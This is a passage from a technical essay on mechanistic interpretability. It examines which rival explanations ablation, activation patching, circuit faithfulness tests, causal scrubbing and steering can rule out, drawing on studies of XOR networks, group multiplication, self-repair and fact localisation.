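| It acts directly on the output | The patch raises the logit of "Paris", and no later layer uses a city | "Paris" also rises when the prompt asks for the country |
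| The intervention opened an unused path | The unmodified model gets the city from somewhere else | The components that carry the patch's effect do almost nothing in normal runs |
| A backup mechanism hides or shares the effect | Another component also supplies the city | Ablating either one changes little, and ablating both removes the answer |
| A different algorithm yields the same outputs | The model reaches the answer by another route | Answers agree on ordinary prompts and differ on unusual ones, or after changes to intermediate steps |

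A result can be strong evidence against one rival and no evidence against another. If patching makes "Paris" the top answer, general disturbance is a poor explanation, as it was for "Sacramento" in the Dallas experiment. But we would also expect "Paris" if the output carried a correlated variable. The correlated-variable rival is the broadest in the table, and it includes the case where a feature is real but its verbal label is slightly wrong.

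An unused path lets a wrong claim pass, because the patch changes the answer through a path that was dormant before. A backup can cause the opposite error and make a correct claim fail. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a model may really use a feature and still work without it when a researcher ablates it. A weak ablation result is therefore poor evidence that a component does nothing.

A different algorithm can go unnoticed as long as the tests stay close to the training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to say whether a string of parentheses was valid. The valid training strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them properly, while the invalid ones failed both conditions. A model could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 models reached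 at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind, so this accuracy didn't show which method a model used. The models were then tested on strings such as "())(()", which has equal numbers but breaks the nesting. Some models accepted these strings, others rejected them, and a small group judged them by the first symbol alone.

### Why rivals are plentiful

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit the same results. The first is underspecification, where the observations are too limited to decide between explanations. It mainly affects probes and other methods that only predict, and the remedy is to restrict the admissible explanations, for instance by allowing only simple probes. The second is overdetermination, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. It mainly affects ablation,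 patching and circuit search, and the remedy is a wider range of interventions.

The paper illustrates overdetermination with a tiny network. It takes an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, copies it into two units $A$ and $B$, and outputs

$$Y = A \lor B,$$

which is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher looks for a circuit by keeping some units and setting the others to 0. Keeping only $A$ reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does keeping only $B$, or both. A preference for the smallest circuit doesn't help, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable and nothing favours one over the other. Ablating one unit at a time is misleading too: the output never changes, so each unit seems not to matter.

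To settle the question, the researcher can set $A$ to 1 while the input is 0. The network outputs 1, whereas someone who thought only $B$ was involved would have predicted 0. Setting $B$ to 1 refutes the account with only $A$ in the same way, leaving only the account with both units. Adding interventions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

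Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively for explanations of a small neural network and counted how many passed their test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Then they ran every subnetwork on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

They looked for ways to read each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation rises step by step over the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The neuron is an OR gate if every level above the lowest counts as "on", and an AND gate if only the highest level does. The 85 subnetworks had an average of 535.8 consistent readings, or 45,543 in all.

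Those readings only had to fit the activations, but the second half of the study used interventions. Méloux and colleagues began with an algorithm, searched for neurons that could hold its intermediate values, and accepted a match only if interchange interventions always produced the output that the algorithm predicted. They found 56 formulas for XOR that a network of this depth could implement, and tried two of them. Both passed, with 159 different matches between them.

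As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm.

These counts overstate the variety somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in a different set of neurons as a separate, incompatible explanation, and they count two circuits that differ by one connection as two. So there aren't 45,543 different theories of how the network computes XOR. But two algorithms with perfect scores are enough to show that the interchange interventions had no severity as a test of one against the other, since either would have passed. The network might implement both, but then the claim that it uses one rather than the other is false.

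Nobody knows how far this applies to language models, because they can't be searched exhaustively. Networks trained on more logic gates at once had fewer explanations, up to about four gates, so a network trained on more tasks may have fewer rival explanations. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

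### The dispute over group multiplication

Researchers who studied the same small networks have disagreed over rivals of this kind. The networks' task was to multiply elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements, an element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. The main example was $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where multiplying means carrying out one rearrangement after another.

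Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer on this task and concluded that they multiply matrices. In mathematics, a representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element of the group so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. On their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

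$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c = ab$.

The researchers had evidence from every stage of the network. Two representations accounted for almost all the variance of the input embeddings and 84.8% of the variance of the logits. They also recovered the matrices $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden layer with a tiny error. When they removed the directions for the larger of the two matrices $\rho(ab)$, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the directions for $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ from the same layer did not raise the loss. They found the same pattern in networks for seven groups.

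In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up and concluded that the networks don't multiply matrices. They proposed that the networks use cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. For example, the rearrangements that send object 1 to place 5 form a coset. In their account, each of the two inputs adds a positive or negative amount to a neuron, and the two amounts cancel exactly when the product lies in the neuron's coset. With 25 such signals, one for each pairing of object and place, the network can identify the product.

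In 228 networks, over 99% of the neurons took values that grouped by coset to some degree. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks for $S_5$. Stander and colleagues also tested interventions derived from their account, which implies that only the cancellation matters. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution should therefore ruin the network, while flipping both should not. Accuracy was 0% after the single flip and 100% after the double flip. Replacing the network's activation function with the absolute value, which makes a neuron respond to any sum other than zero, reduced the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$.

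The rival explanations could also account for most of the earlier evidence. A neuron that is constant on cosets will also look as though it belongs to a particular representation, and a network that counts the cosets that $ab$ and $c$ share will produce scores that correlate with the traces. Recovering $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden layer is stronger evidence about what information the layer contains than about which algorithm the network uses, since a network that worked out $ab$ by another method might also contain $\rho(ab)$ in readable form.

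Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described the neurons correctly. Each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only permute. For the most common four-dimensional representation of $S_5$, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors. A neuron built this way belongs to one representation and is also constant on cosets. Neither team had explained how the neurons jointly produce the answer. Chughtai and colleagues had left the multiplication step unexplained, and the coset account was compatible with many choices of weights, including some that would perform badly.

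The new account also explained a puzzle from the first study, in which networks learned one four-dimensional representation of $S_5$ much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set has 5 vectors for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs. A program takes the network's weights and an interpretation, builds the idealised network that the interpretation describes, and calculates how far the real one can depart from it. The result is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the interpretation captures the mechanism, the guarantee should be high, and the program should run faster than trying every input. They did this for 100 networks trained on $S_5$:

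| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantees averaged 50.4%, but they were near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Inspection showed that many of the networks with 0% guarantees departed from the new account. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams had reported, so checking for those properties could not have revealed the difference.

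The interventions had not revealed it either. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction, so a wrong interpretation would have passed. The demand that an account specify the computation closely enough to guarantee the answer moved the dispute forward. The proofs also have a weakness, because turning an informal account into a program involves choices, and a pessimistic choice can produce a guarantee of 0% for an account that is partly right. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a high guarantee as strong evidence for an account and a low one as weak evidence against it.

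He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, later proved that for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single representation, with weights of the simple form that Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof assumes a squared activation function and training on the complete multiplication table. Its explanation of how the neurons combine covers only groups in which the order of multiplication makes no difference, which excludes $S_5$. Researchers still use both of the original accounts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the coset account to addition, and *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) builds on the matrix algorithm.

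### Whether prediction and control are enough

A pragmatist would say that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control a network, and that there is no need to find out whether it is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues consider this a reasonable response to their results, provided that researchers state the practical goal. Li and colleagues go further and adopt instrumentalism, the view that science aims to predict what we can observe and needn't describe what lies behind it.

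Their parentheses experiment supports this view. In some models, certain attention heads tracked violations of the nesting rule on ordinary strings. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the unusual strings too, so the heads predicted behaviour that the researchers hadn't yet seen. But ablation showed that some types of these heads worked against the nesting rule. A researcher who had insisted on a causal role would have discarded a useful predictor. However, the prediction rests on a correlation across small models of one design, so researchers would have to establish it again for other kinds of model.

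A claim of control also requires less evidence than a claim about the mechanism. The researcher has to show that the intervention produces the behaviour on the kind of prompt where people will use it, that the side effects are tolerable, and that no simpler method does better. In a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, steering a model's output language with directions computed from average activations scored 84.5, while steering with directions built from SAE features scored 42.3. For someone who wants French output, that is a good reason to choose the averages, but it doesn't show how the model represents French. Even a claim of control needs a comparison, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a method can look useful until someone tries it on a network with random weights.

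A control claim is easier to test, but it supports fewer conclusions. Suppose a company finds a direction that makes its model refuse more often, and tests it thoroughly on known jailbreaks. The company can use the direction to block those jailbreaks, but it can't infer that the model is about to comply whenever the direction is inactive, because the model may normally refuse through some other mechanism. It also can't infer that the direction will stop a new kind of jailbreak. Both inferences depend on how the model normally produces refusals, so the company would first have to rule out the rivals it could ignore when it only wanted control.

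## What ablation and activation patching rule out

No single intervention excludes all seven rivals in the table above. Ablation excludes the fewest, and activation patching can exclude more if the researcher picks the second prompt well. Circuit tests and causal scrubbing apply these operations to many components at once to check an account of how they work together.

### What to put in place of the component

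An ablation replaces a component's output with another value and measures the change in the model's score, such as the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome". The average change over a set of prompts is the component's total effect, because it includes how later layers respond to the replacement.

Researchers usually replace a component's output with zeros, its average over a set of prompts, or its output on another prompt drawn at random, which is called resampling. Suppose that on prompts of the form "The [landmark] is in", the layer-10 MLP's output encodes both that the sentence is about a place and which city the landmark is in. Zeros remove both, while resampling from other landmark prompts keeps the first and changes only the city. Averaging over those prompts also keeps what they share, though the result may be a state that no prompt would produce. If accuracy falls after zero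 ablation, the MLP might encode only that the sentence is about a place, but that explanation is much weaker if accuracy falls after resampling.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates this difference with a tiny transformer whose workings are known exactly because it was compiled from a program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. Zeroing the connection destroys this information and the model fails, but resampling has no effect because positions are the same in every input. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task, and Miller and colleagues concluded that researchers have to decide this before they choose a replacement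 value.

More recent work shows that replacement values also differ in strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four open models judge statements true or false. They paired each statement $x$ with a partner $x'$ that differs only in the asserted fact. If a neuron's activation is $a(x)$ on the statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, and $c$ is the midpoint of the two, then replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

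$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(c - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the signal that separates true from false, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner (invented figures), zero ablation has a dose of −2 on the true statement, which pushes the activation past its value on the false one. On the false statement the dose is +2, which strengthens the signal that the researcher meant to remove. If the two activations were 3 and 2.8, the dose on the true statement would be −29. Replacing the activation with an average gives a dose close to 0 overall but not on individual pairs, and replacing it with a resampled value gives a dose that depends on the other prompt.

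If the score drops, the researcher can reject the hypothesis that the component has no effect on the answer under that replacement. The drop does not rule out most other explanations, including that the replacement disrupted the model in general or that the component matters for every task.

### Damage without function

Jonas and Kording ablated parts of a machine that engineers understand completely, and showed how little one can learn about a component's function from the drop in performance when it is removed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the chip of about 3,500 transistors from an early Atari games console. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

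Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest, when removed, stopped only one game. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might call a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", and could defend the name by pointing out that the other two games still ran without it.

Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong. Transistors implement simple operations, such as adding binary digits, and removing one stops only Donkey Kong if the other games tested don't need its operation. A fourth game might need it. Jonas and Kording called the finding "grossly misleading", even though their experiment had advantages over ablation in a language model: the simulation was deterministic, they could remove each transistor cleanly, and they tested every transistor on several behaviours.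 Their test of the claim "this transistor is for Donkey Kong" had a high false pass rate, because any transistor in a circuit that only Donkey Kong used would have passed.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests testing behaviours that isolate one operation, for example by having a chip repeat the same calculation at every step. The equivalent for a language model is a narrow set of prompts across which few computations vary. Such tests would help locate the operation, but the researcher would still have to find out what it is.

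### Function without damage

If a model still works after a component is ablated, that doesn't show the component does nothing, because later layers often make up for the ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported this in *The Hydra Effect*, which tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and later layers can react.

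On most prompts and in most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of information. For example, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 began to contribute more. Late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer's logit down, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers named this compensation after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

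Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt, and sometimes it more than made up for the ablated head. Part of it came from the final rescaling step, which changes the size of all the remaining contributions when one is removed.

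The best-known case is a circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads called name-movers help to write the name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that ablating all three lowers the correct name's lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the backups as well brings the damage to 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects.

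Gong and colleagues also proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in every measurement of single units in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the name-movers present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much the effect of ablation grows when the name-movers are gone. This ranking separated the known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were removed instead, the AUROC was 0.40, so the backups responded to the loss of the name-movers in particular. In tests on four kinds of mechanism, the growth scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12.

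Ahmad and colleagues disagree that anything dormant wakes up. They think that the compensating units oppose the ablated component all the time, and that ablation only releases this opposition. If a backup switched on when the signal disappeared, its contribution would stay flat until the signal was weak and then rise. They varied the dose in steps and found something close to a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

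where $E_r$ is how much unit $r$ contributes to the correct verdict. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the unit works against the ablated neuron's signal. In Gemma 2, one neuron's contribution went from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal. Of 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range.

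This evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task and from units chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Both kinds of response may occur. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads, one at a time, from Pythia-410M, a small open model. As the removals went on, backup heads contributed more, and other heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped doing so.

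On either account, a researcher who wants to rule out compensation has to ablate several components together. This soon takes a lot of compute if nobody knows which ones to combine.

### Patching and the second prompt

Activation patching, which researchers usually score by recovery, is the same operation as resample ablation, but it tests a more specific prediction. Ablation tests whether "Rome" becomes less likely, which nearly any damage could cause. A researcher who patches from the Louvre prompt predicts that "Paris" will replace "Rome". A random disturbance would seldom produce "Paris", so patching is the more severe test.

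A patch can only reveal variables that have different values in the two prompts. In Miller and colleagues' version of the IOI task, the first prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". If the second prompt is the same except that Mary buys the flowers, the patch varies which name occurs twice, and therefore the correct answer. If the second prompt is instead "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", every name changes and none is repeated, so a head that tracks names and a head that detects repetition could both show an effect. Neither patch would find the mechanism that makes the model predict a name at all, because a name should come next in both prompts.

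Mueller and colleagues therefore fix the second prompt for every example in their benchmark. They point out that putting a random name into the second prompt changes the task to choosing the right name over a random one, rather than producing the right name. If a patch has no effect, the component may still carry a variable that the two prompts share. If it has an effect, any variable that differs between the prompts might be responsible, and the researcher needs further prompts to separate these variables.

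The direction of the patch matters too. In the small network from the previous section, which outputs $A \lor B$, patching in $A = 0$ on input 1 changes nothing, while patching in $A = 1$ on input 0 changes the output. In a network that outputs 1 only if both units are 1, the results are reversed. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss A's effect in one of the two networks. Gong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chen and others that combines both directions to recover paths that standard circuit searches miss.

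Even a successful patch doesn't show that the model normally uses the path through which the patch had its effect. Patching a component's complete output does at least rule out the possibility that the researcher tuned the intervention until it worked, because there are no parameters to fit. Methods that learn which part of the output to patch don't rule this out.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

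Researchers have also used patching to decide which weights to edit. To change what a model outputs about the Space Needle, for example, they would find the layer that stores the fact and edit that layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach and found almost no connection between how strongly patching points to a layer and how well editing that layer works.

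They located facts by causal tracing, a form of patching with a noisy input. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then copies MLP outputs from the clean run into the noisy one, a few adjacent layers at a time, and measures how much of the probability returns:

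$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy, patched}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noisy}).$$

A large tracing effect at a layer suggests that the MLP outputs around it carry the fact. For 652 facts, Hase and colleagues compared these effects with how well ROME, an editing method, could make the model assert a false alternative by changing the weights at a given layer. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13).

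These percentages probably overstate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. They concluded that tracing shows where information about the fact is during a run, while editing shows where a change can override it, which is possible at many layers.

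Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a model represents something. An earlier study had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the location of truthfulness, and had steered those heads to make the model more truthful. Steering 16 random heads in the same way worked much less well, which looked like good evidence for the location. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as retraining all the attention layers. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own, and none had stood out in the probing.

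Here the false pass rate was so high that a successful edit provided hardly any evidence for the location. This result doesn't carry over directly to patching, because an optimised edit can introduce information that the component never carries, whereas a patch only inserts a value that the component had on some real prompt.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The claim that a circuit produces a behaviour concerns many components together, so researchers usually test it in reverse. They leave the circuit alone, ablate everything outside it, and check whether the behaviour survives. A circuit that reproduces the full model's behaviour is faithful. Mueller and colleagues compute

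$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference for the circuit $C$, the full network $N$, and the network with everything ablated, $\varnothing$. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model.

The original 2023 study of the IOI circuit reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, calculated by dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's without the correction for $\varnothing$. In 2024, Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable choices and got scores above 100% and below 0%. They ablated connections instead of whole heads, used resampled values instead of averages, and ablated every token position instead of only some. The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. If the full model's logit differences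 on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Scores varied widely across real prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

A complete circuit must also respond to further damage as the full model does. In the network that computes $A \lor B$, a circuit containing only $A$ is faithful if the researcher sets $B$ to 0. But removing $A$ destroys the circuit's output and leaves the full network's unchanged, so the circuit is incomplete. The result also depends on the replacement value. If $B$ takes its value from a random input, the circuit gives the wrong answer whenever the true input is 0 and $B$ happens to be 1, so it also fails the faithfulness test.

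Gong and colleagues measure incompleteness as the difference between the drops caused by removing the three name-movers from the full model and from the circuit. It was 0.47 for the primary IOI circuit and 0.30 for the documented circuit with backups. Adding eight heads chosen by their method to the primary circuit reduced that circuit's incompleteness to 0.24. A simpler method reduced it to 0.18, but did so by picking heads with large effects in general. Removing those heads did not have the same consequences as removing the known backups, so the better score did not mean that the method had found the right heads.

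Minimality means that the circuit contains nothing superfluous. Without it, the whole network would be the best circuit, since it is trivially faithful and complete. But the two criteria can conflict: in the $A \lor B$ network, either unit is superfluous as long as the other is there, and a complete circuit needs both. Mueller and colleagues deal with size by measuring faithfulness for circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. One of their summary scores is the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness,

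$$\mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert \, dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the connections, and lower is better. Another score rewards circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the full model. Researchers had used "faithfulness" for both goals. A circuit that leaves out the heads working against the right answer can excel at the task while misrepresenting the model.

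A shared evaluation makes scores comparable, but it still favours certain ways of finding a circuit. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) tested every circuit by patching from the fixed second prompts. One method for finding the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small had a CMD of 0.03 when it also used these prompts and 0.29 when it used averages, while a random circuit scored 0.75. However, in a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, using averages identified the true connections slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73. Some of the gap on GPT-2 small may therefore arise because the search and the test used the same kind of patching.

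A faithful circuit is enough to produce the behaviour under the chosen ablation, but it may not be the only such circuit, as the 85 subnetworks that computed XOR in the previous section showed. A faithfulness score also doesn't test what any of the components represent.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, does test what the parts represent. The researcher writes the interpretation as a graph of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. They then replace activations wherever the interpretation implies that this shouldn't matter. If a part supposedly computes only whether a number is greater than 3, its activation on the input 5 can be replaced with its activation on 8. If a part is irrelevant under the interpretation, its activation can come from any input. Finally, the researcher compares the network's average error after these replacements,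 called the scrubbed loss, with its original loss. The loss should stay about the same if the interpretation is correct and rise if it is wrong.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tries the method on small artificial programs with known workings. One program adds four digits in a fixed order, and the paper tests 24 interpretations, each with a different order. The correct order had a loss of 0, and random labels had a loss of 68.2. Swapping the first two digits did not raise the loss, because their sum is the same either way. The more intermediate sums an interpretation got wrong, the higher its loss.

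Another program shows how causal scrubbing can fail. Its input is three digits followed by either +1 or −1, and it should output the sum of all four numbers, but it mistakenly adds 2 to that sum. To test the false interpretation that the program ignores the last number, causal scrubbing replaces that number with one from a random input. For the input 3, 4, 5, +1, the correct answer is 13 and the program outputs 15. If the replacement is −1, the program outputs 13, the correct answer for the original input.

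| Last number | Share of cases | Error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1/2 | 2 |
| +1 becomes −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| −1 becomes +1 | 1/4 | 4 |

The average error is $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac14 \cdot 4 = 2$, the same as before, because the improvements and the harm cancel out. The false interpretation therefore gets a perfect score, even though the program does much better than random labels, which give an error of 6. This cancellation can happen only if the network makes mistakes to begin with, since otherwise no replacement could reduce its error. Looking at individual inputs would reveal the problem, because the error changes in half the cases, and so would comparing the program's outputs before and after scrubbing.

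Causal scrubbing has a second weakness, even when the network makes no mistakes. If the interpretation is only "this part sorts the list", it will pass whichever sorting algorithm the part uses. The test can support a particular algorithm only if the interpretation specifies its intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues later found a related problem in trained networks, where two different algorithms for XOR both passed interchange interventions. Full causal scrubbing also takes a lot of computation, because the number of paths through a transformer grows exponentially with the number of layers.

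One commenter on the post suggests treating causal scrubbing as a way to derive a demanding prediction from the interpretation. False interpretations can yield true predictions, so a pass is never conclusive. A clear failure is much harder to explain away, because the interpretation implied that the replacements would preserve the model's behavior.

### Which rivals each test excludes

The table shows whether a pass rules out each of the seven rivals. In the last two columns, a pass means that the behaviour survived the intervention, and a general disturbance would usually have disrupted it.

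| Rival | Ablation | Activation patching | Circuit faithfulness | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance of this size would do it | No | Mostly, if the predicted answer appears | Mostly | Mostly |
| The part matters for everything | Only if other tasks survive | Mostly, if the predicted answer appears | Partly, with averages or resampled values | Mostly |
| It carries a correlated variable | No | Only if the two prompts separate the variables | No | Only if the data vary them separately |
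| It acts directly on the output | No | Only with prompts that ask for something else | No | No |
| The intervention opened an unused path | No | No | No | No |
| A backup hides or shares the effect | Only if the researcher ablates both | Partly, if done in both directions | Only with a completeness test | Partly |
| A different algorithm yields the same outputs | No | Partly, through intermediate values | No | Only if the interpretation states the steps |

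## What steering and learned subspaces rule out

When researchers patch a component's full output, they have nothing to tune. In steering, they choose a direction and a strength. In distributed alignment search, training optimizes the direction to produce the predicted result. Each of these choices gives a wrong interpretation another way to pass the test.

### What a successful push shows

Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is usually a difference between average activations or an SAE feature's direction. Suppose the interpretation predicts that "Paris" will gain on "Rome". Let $z$ be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and let $w$ be the gradient of $z$, which is the direction in which a small change to $h$ raises $z$ fastest. For a small push,

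$$\text{change in } z \approx \alpha\, w^\top v.$$

This is positive for half of all possible directions, so a random direction has a 50% chance of passing if any gain for "Paris" counts. Requiring a large gain makes the test harder, because most directions are nearly perpendicular to $w$. In a residual stream with 768 dimensions, like GPT-2 small's, a random direction typically needs about 28 times the strength of the best one to have the same effect. But raising $\alpha$ until the answer changes removes much of this difficulty. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that some experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku multiplied feature values by up to 15.

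If the model answers "Paris" and the rest of its text stays coherent, that is good evidence that adding $v$ can control the answer, but it doesn't rule out most other explanations of the mechanism. It is much weaker evidence that the model relies on $v$ without steering, because steering puts the model in the state $h + \alpha v$, which it may never reach on its own.

To test whether the model normally uses $v$, a researcher can remove the component along $v$ on prompts about Paris and check whether "Paris" is still the top prediction. Another option is to patch only the component along $v$ from one run into another. Both interventions change a component that is present in an ordinary run.

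An SAE rebuilds the activations only approximately, so a researcher who edits a feature and puts the rebuilt state into the model also removes whatever the SAE failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference the edit makes, $h' = h + D(z' - z)$, where $z$ and $z'$ are here the feature coefficients before and after the edit. This keeps the reconstruction error out of the measured effect, but the new state may still be one the model never produces.

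### A push through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues built a small network in which steering works for the wrong reason. A state of four numbers feeds three units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is high enough. The network answers A if the three outputs sum to more than 0, and B otherwise. There are two natural states for A and two for B. The steering vector $v$ is the average A state minus the average B state.

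| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state + $v$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state + $v$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering with $v$ changes both B answers to A, but for the first B state, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who saw only the answers would conclude that $v$ produces A through the network's usual computation.

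Grant and colleagues try to fix this by projecting the steered state onto the nearest weighted average of natural A states. Unit 3 then becomes inactive and the answer is B again, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. But the projection also cancels the change in the second B state, which had used unit 1 just as a natural A state does. It turns both steered states into the average of the two A states, which this network would classify as B. So if steering fails after projection, the effect depended on the unnatural part of the state, but it didn't necessarily use an unnatural path.

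An unnatural state can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In a larger version of the network, a number from elsewhere in the input can make the network answer C. With the first steered state, the network still answers A when that number is below 0.75, but answers C when it is above 0.75. In unmodified runs, no value below 1 would produce C. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would report that the steering had no side effects.

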